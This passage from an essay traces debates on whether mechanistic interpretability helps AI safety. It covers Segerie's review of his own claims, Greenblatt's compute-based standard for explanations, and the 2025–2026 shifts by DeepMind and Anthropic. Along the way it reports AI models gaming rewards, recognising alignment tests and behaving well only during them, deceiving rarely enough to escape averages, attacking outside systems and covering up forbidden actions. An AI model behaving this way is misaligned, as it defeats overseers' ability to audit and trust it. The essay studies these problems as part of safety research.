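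Nanda sided with Ngo and Shah. Their argument is a convincing reason to fund some curiosity-driven work, because requiring a plan would have excluded many great discoveries. It is much less useful for deciding how many people should do that work, and Ngo's examples are all projects that succeeded. Potts says that if his own livelihood depended on judging the risk from a model, he would rely on a massive amount of adversarial behavioural testing for now, and invest seriously in interpretability for when those tests begin to fail.

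### Segerie's verdict on himself

At the end of 2024, Segerie reviewed his claims and marked each by how well he thought it had held up.

| Claim in 2023 | Verdict | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Other methods usually do the job better | Basically right so far, but uncertain | He could not name one mechanistic technique that beat ordinary methods on a realistic task |
| Interpretability does not predict future systems | Right | It had not yet done so reliably |
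| Auditing for deception is out of reach | Somewhat too strong | Auditing without interpretability was still much simpler |
| Listing every feature will not work | Possibly wrong | Sparse autoencoders had worked better than he expected, but left large gaps |
| Useful results will be too dangerous to publish | Wrong | Better dictionaries seemed unlikely to advance capabilities much |
| Too many junior researchers choose the field | Right | He was glad that training courses had since become more varied |

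He also said he should have been more charitable about the value of simply understanding models, which brings his view closer to Ngo's. He did not change his priorities. He had co-founded a French centre for AI safety and was confident that this reduced risk more than his earlier technical work had.

His first claim now needs some qualification. The three best tools in *AuditBench* used only model outputs, as he would have predicted. But in OpenAI's research on personas, a version of GPT-4o that had learned to cheat for rewards scored 0% on the main misalignment test, the same as the original model, even though its "toxic persona" feature was noticeably more active. Examining the internals showed a difference that the standard behavioural test had missed, although a better behavioural test might have found it too.

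### How much an explanation has to explain

Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research set a much higher standard for mechanistic interpretability, by which he meant building up an understanding from small components. Commenting on Segerie's critique, he wrote that it probably had to succeed very ambitiously to be useful. In his view, researchers would have to be able to pick a part of a model at random and almost always account for 90% of the optimisation that training had applied to it. Roughly, an AI built from their explanation would have to perform as well as the original would have with 90% of its training compute.

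This is far more demanding than explaining 90% of the model's performance, because each further improvement in a model takes more compute than the last. An invented example shows the difference. Suppose that a model that knows nothing has a loss of 10, that the finished model has a loss of 2, and that a model trained with a fraction *c* of the compute has a loss of

L = 2 × c^(−0.05)

An explanation that recovers 90% of the gap between 10 and 2 has a loss of 2.8. Solving for *c* gives (2.8 / 2)^(−20), or about 0.0012.

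| Share of the loss explained | Resulting loss | Equivalent share of training compute |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2.80 | 0.12% |
| 95% | 2.40 | 2.6% |
| 99% | 2.08 | 46% |
| 99.87% | 2.01 | 90% |

Greenblatt thought existing work was very far from this. He estimated that the account of InceptionV1's curve detectors explained about half of the loss, which was probably well under 10% of the optimisation. He also estimated that human concepts might make a satisfactory explanation 1,000 times shorter than the model itself, but for a model with a trillion parameters it would still be at least 100 million words, or 200,000 pages. He was more hopeful about methods, such as probes, that start from a high-level question, because they could be useful without this kind of success.

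However, average loss is an imperfect guide to what matters for safety. If a model deceives people once in a million answers, the deception hardly affects the average, so it could fall within the unexplained 0.13%. Conversely, an explanation that covers little of the model could still be useful if it covers the parts relevant to safety.

In a later discussion of Greenblatt's views, a commenter built a plan on this second possibility. The commenter suspected that most researchers in the field did not really depend on explaining nearly everything. A model might have one feature for "this is true" and another for "people believe this", as in the ELK problem. The two features match on every example that people can label, so a probe might learn either. Researchers with a rough understanding of the model could collect all the features that fit the examples and accept a statement only if all of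 them mark it as true. Or they might notice that one feature depends on others involved in reasoning about people, and discard it.

Something similar had worked on a small scale. In a bird-classification task where the background was a misleading clue, researchers worked out roughly what different attention heads in an image model did, and disabled those most likely to rely on misleading clues. The classifier then generalised better without any new labels.

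Greenblatt found the plan reasonable but doubted that a large model would be so tidy. Researchers might find 30,000 features that all look somewhat like truth, with no clear line between the real ones and the rest. Requiring every feature to agree would then fail, because the errors add up. If each feature wrongly rejects 1% of true statements, independently of the others, five features together accept 95% of them but 300 accept only 5%. He also asked why researchers should choose among features when they could train several different probes and examine what each one depends on. The commenter said it would be very exciting if that worked.

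Neither side could settle the question by argument, because it depends on how real models organise their knowledge. But they did narrow their disagreement. Greenblatt accepted that partial understanding could help, and the commenter accepted that it had to do better than a probe.

### The change of course in 2025 and 2026

Two years after Nanda sided with Ngo, he adopted a standard closer to Segerie's. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) explained why Google DeepMind's team had stopped aiming at near-complete reverse engineering. The goal still seemed far out of reach to them, although they could not rule out that more time and investment would change this, and they did not want everyone else to stop. Robert Wiblin, introducing an interview with Nanda for 80,000 Hours, said the most ambitious vision Nanda once had for the field was probably dead.

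The team now ties its research to proxy tasks, which are measurable problems chosen so that success would be real evidence of progress towards making advanced AI safe. Nanda and his co-authors thought they had lost time on sparse autoencoders because they lacked such tasks. They had tracked how accurately a sparse autoencoder's dictionary rebuilt a model's internal states with few active entries, but did not know how accurate it had to be, or what a better score would let anyone do. After six months they had learned little about whether the dictionaries could make any internal state readable.

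They also recommend "method minimalism", which means starting with the simplest methods, such as prompting, probes or reading the model's written reasoning, and designing something new only when those fail. Casper had wanted interpretability to compete with ordinary methods in this way.

Their leading example comes from Anthropic's tests of Claude Sonnet 4.5. On the existing alignment tests, the model's rate of misaligned behaviour had unexpectedly fallen to 0%. The model had become better at recognising tests and behaved well in them. When Anthropic's researchers subtracted a direction associated with that recognition from the model's internal state, the rate rose to about 8%. This comes close to the realistic success that Segerie had been unable to name a year earlier. It required access to the model's internals but very little understanding of how the model worked, so it supports the broader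 field more than it supports reverse engineering. Nanda and his co-authors accept this and say they now propose something wider than mechanistic interpretability.

Ngo objected again, this time to Nanda's own team. He doubted that people who focus on theories of change, comparative advantage and results within ten years would make important scientific discoveries. He asked readers to imagine Darwin trying to predict the effects of the theory of evolution before he had thought of it. His larger complaint, directed more at other parts of AI safety than at this team, was that many researchers no longer even aspired to solve alignment. Shah replied that some people believe that many modest improvements can reduce risk substantially, and that most progress happens this way. Another commenter observed that open-ended curiosity had also driven much of the AI progress that now worried everyone.

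*Interpretability Can Be Actionable* takes a position between Ngo's and Nanda's. It defines work as actionable if the findings lead people to make decisions they otherwise wouldn't, for a purpose outside interpretability. It judges the work by how precisely the researchers specify the action and how well they have tested it. A remark that a circuit "could inform safety research" scores low on both, while a tested method for editing a model scores high. The paper accepts exploratory work as legitimate, but says researchers should keep track of what their findings make possible. Unlike Nanda's team, it counts better performance as a benefit in its own right, which makes the objection about speeding up AI more pressing.

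Lindsey announced on 3 December 2026 that Anthropic's interpretability team, for years the most prominent advocate of full reverse engineering, had also shifted substantially towards research that should affect safety work immediately or within 6 to 18 months. One reason is that monitors can now learn less from models' written reasoning, which makes it more urgent to inspect internal activity directly. Another is the growing number of real incidents, including attacks on outside computer systems and attempts to cover up forbidden actions. Investigating these often requires knowing what a model was "thinking" when it acted, which its outputs may not show.

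All three keep some of the arguments of 2022 and drop or demote others.

| | Keeps | Drops or demotes |
|---|---|---|
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Helping with audits before release; building simple tools that use a model's internals | Near-complete reverse engineering as the team's goal; dictionary quality as a measure of progress |
| *Interpretability Can Be Actionable*, 2026 | Auditing; regulation; deliberate design; learning from models that outperform people | The assumption that understanding a model must surely help somehow |
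| Anthropic, 2026 | Catching misalignment in training and use; explaining why a model misbehaved; predicting the effects of training | A full account of a model's mechanisms as the main focus |

The force multiplier theory, which Nanda's discussion group rated highest, has held up best. The most ambitious form of auditing, in which researchers understand a model well enough to rule out hidden dangers, has lost the most support. *Interpretability Can Be Actionable* still argues that nobody can fully establish a model's alignment without interpretability, but concedes that verifying the absence of dangerous mechanisms remains largely unsolved.

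These changes are only partly evidence that reverse engineering is infeasible. DeepMind's team did cite disappointing progress, but Lindsey's first reasons are new needs. A team with urgent incidents to investigate might postpone long-term work even if it still expected that work to succeed. Anthropic had published the one-layer study by Turner and colleagues less than four months earlier.
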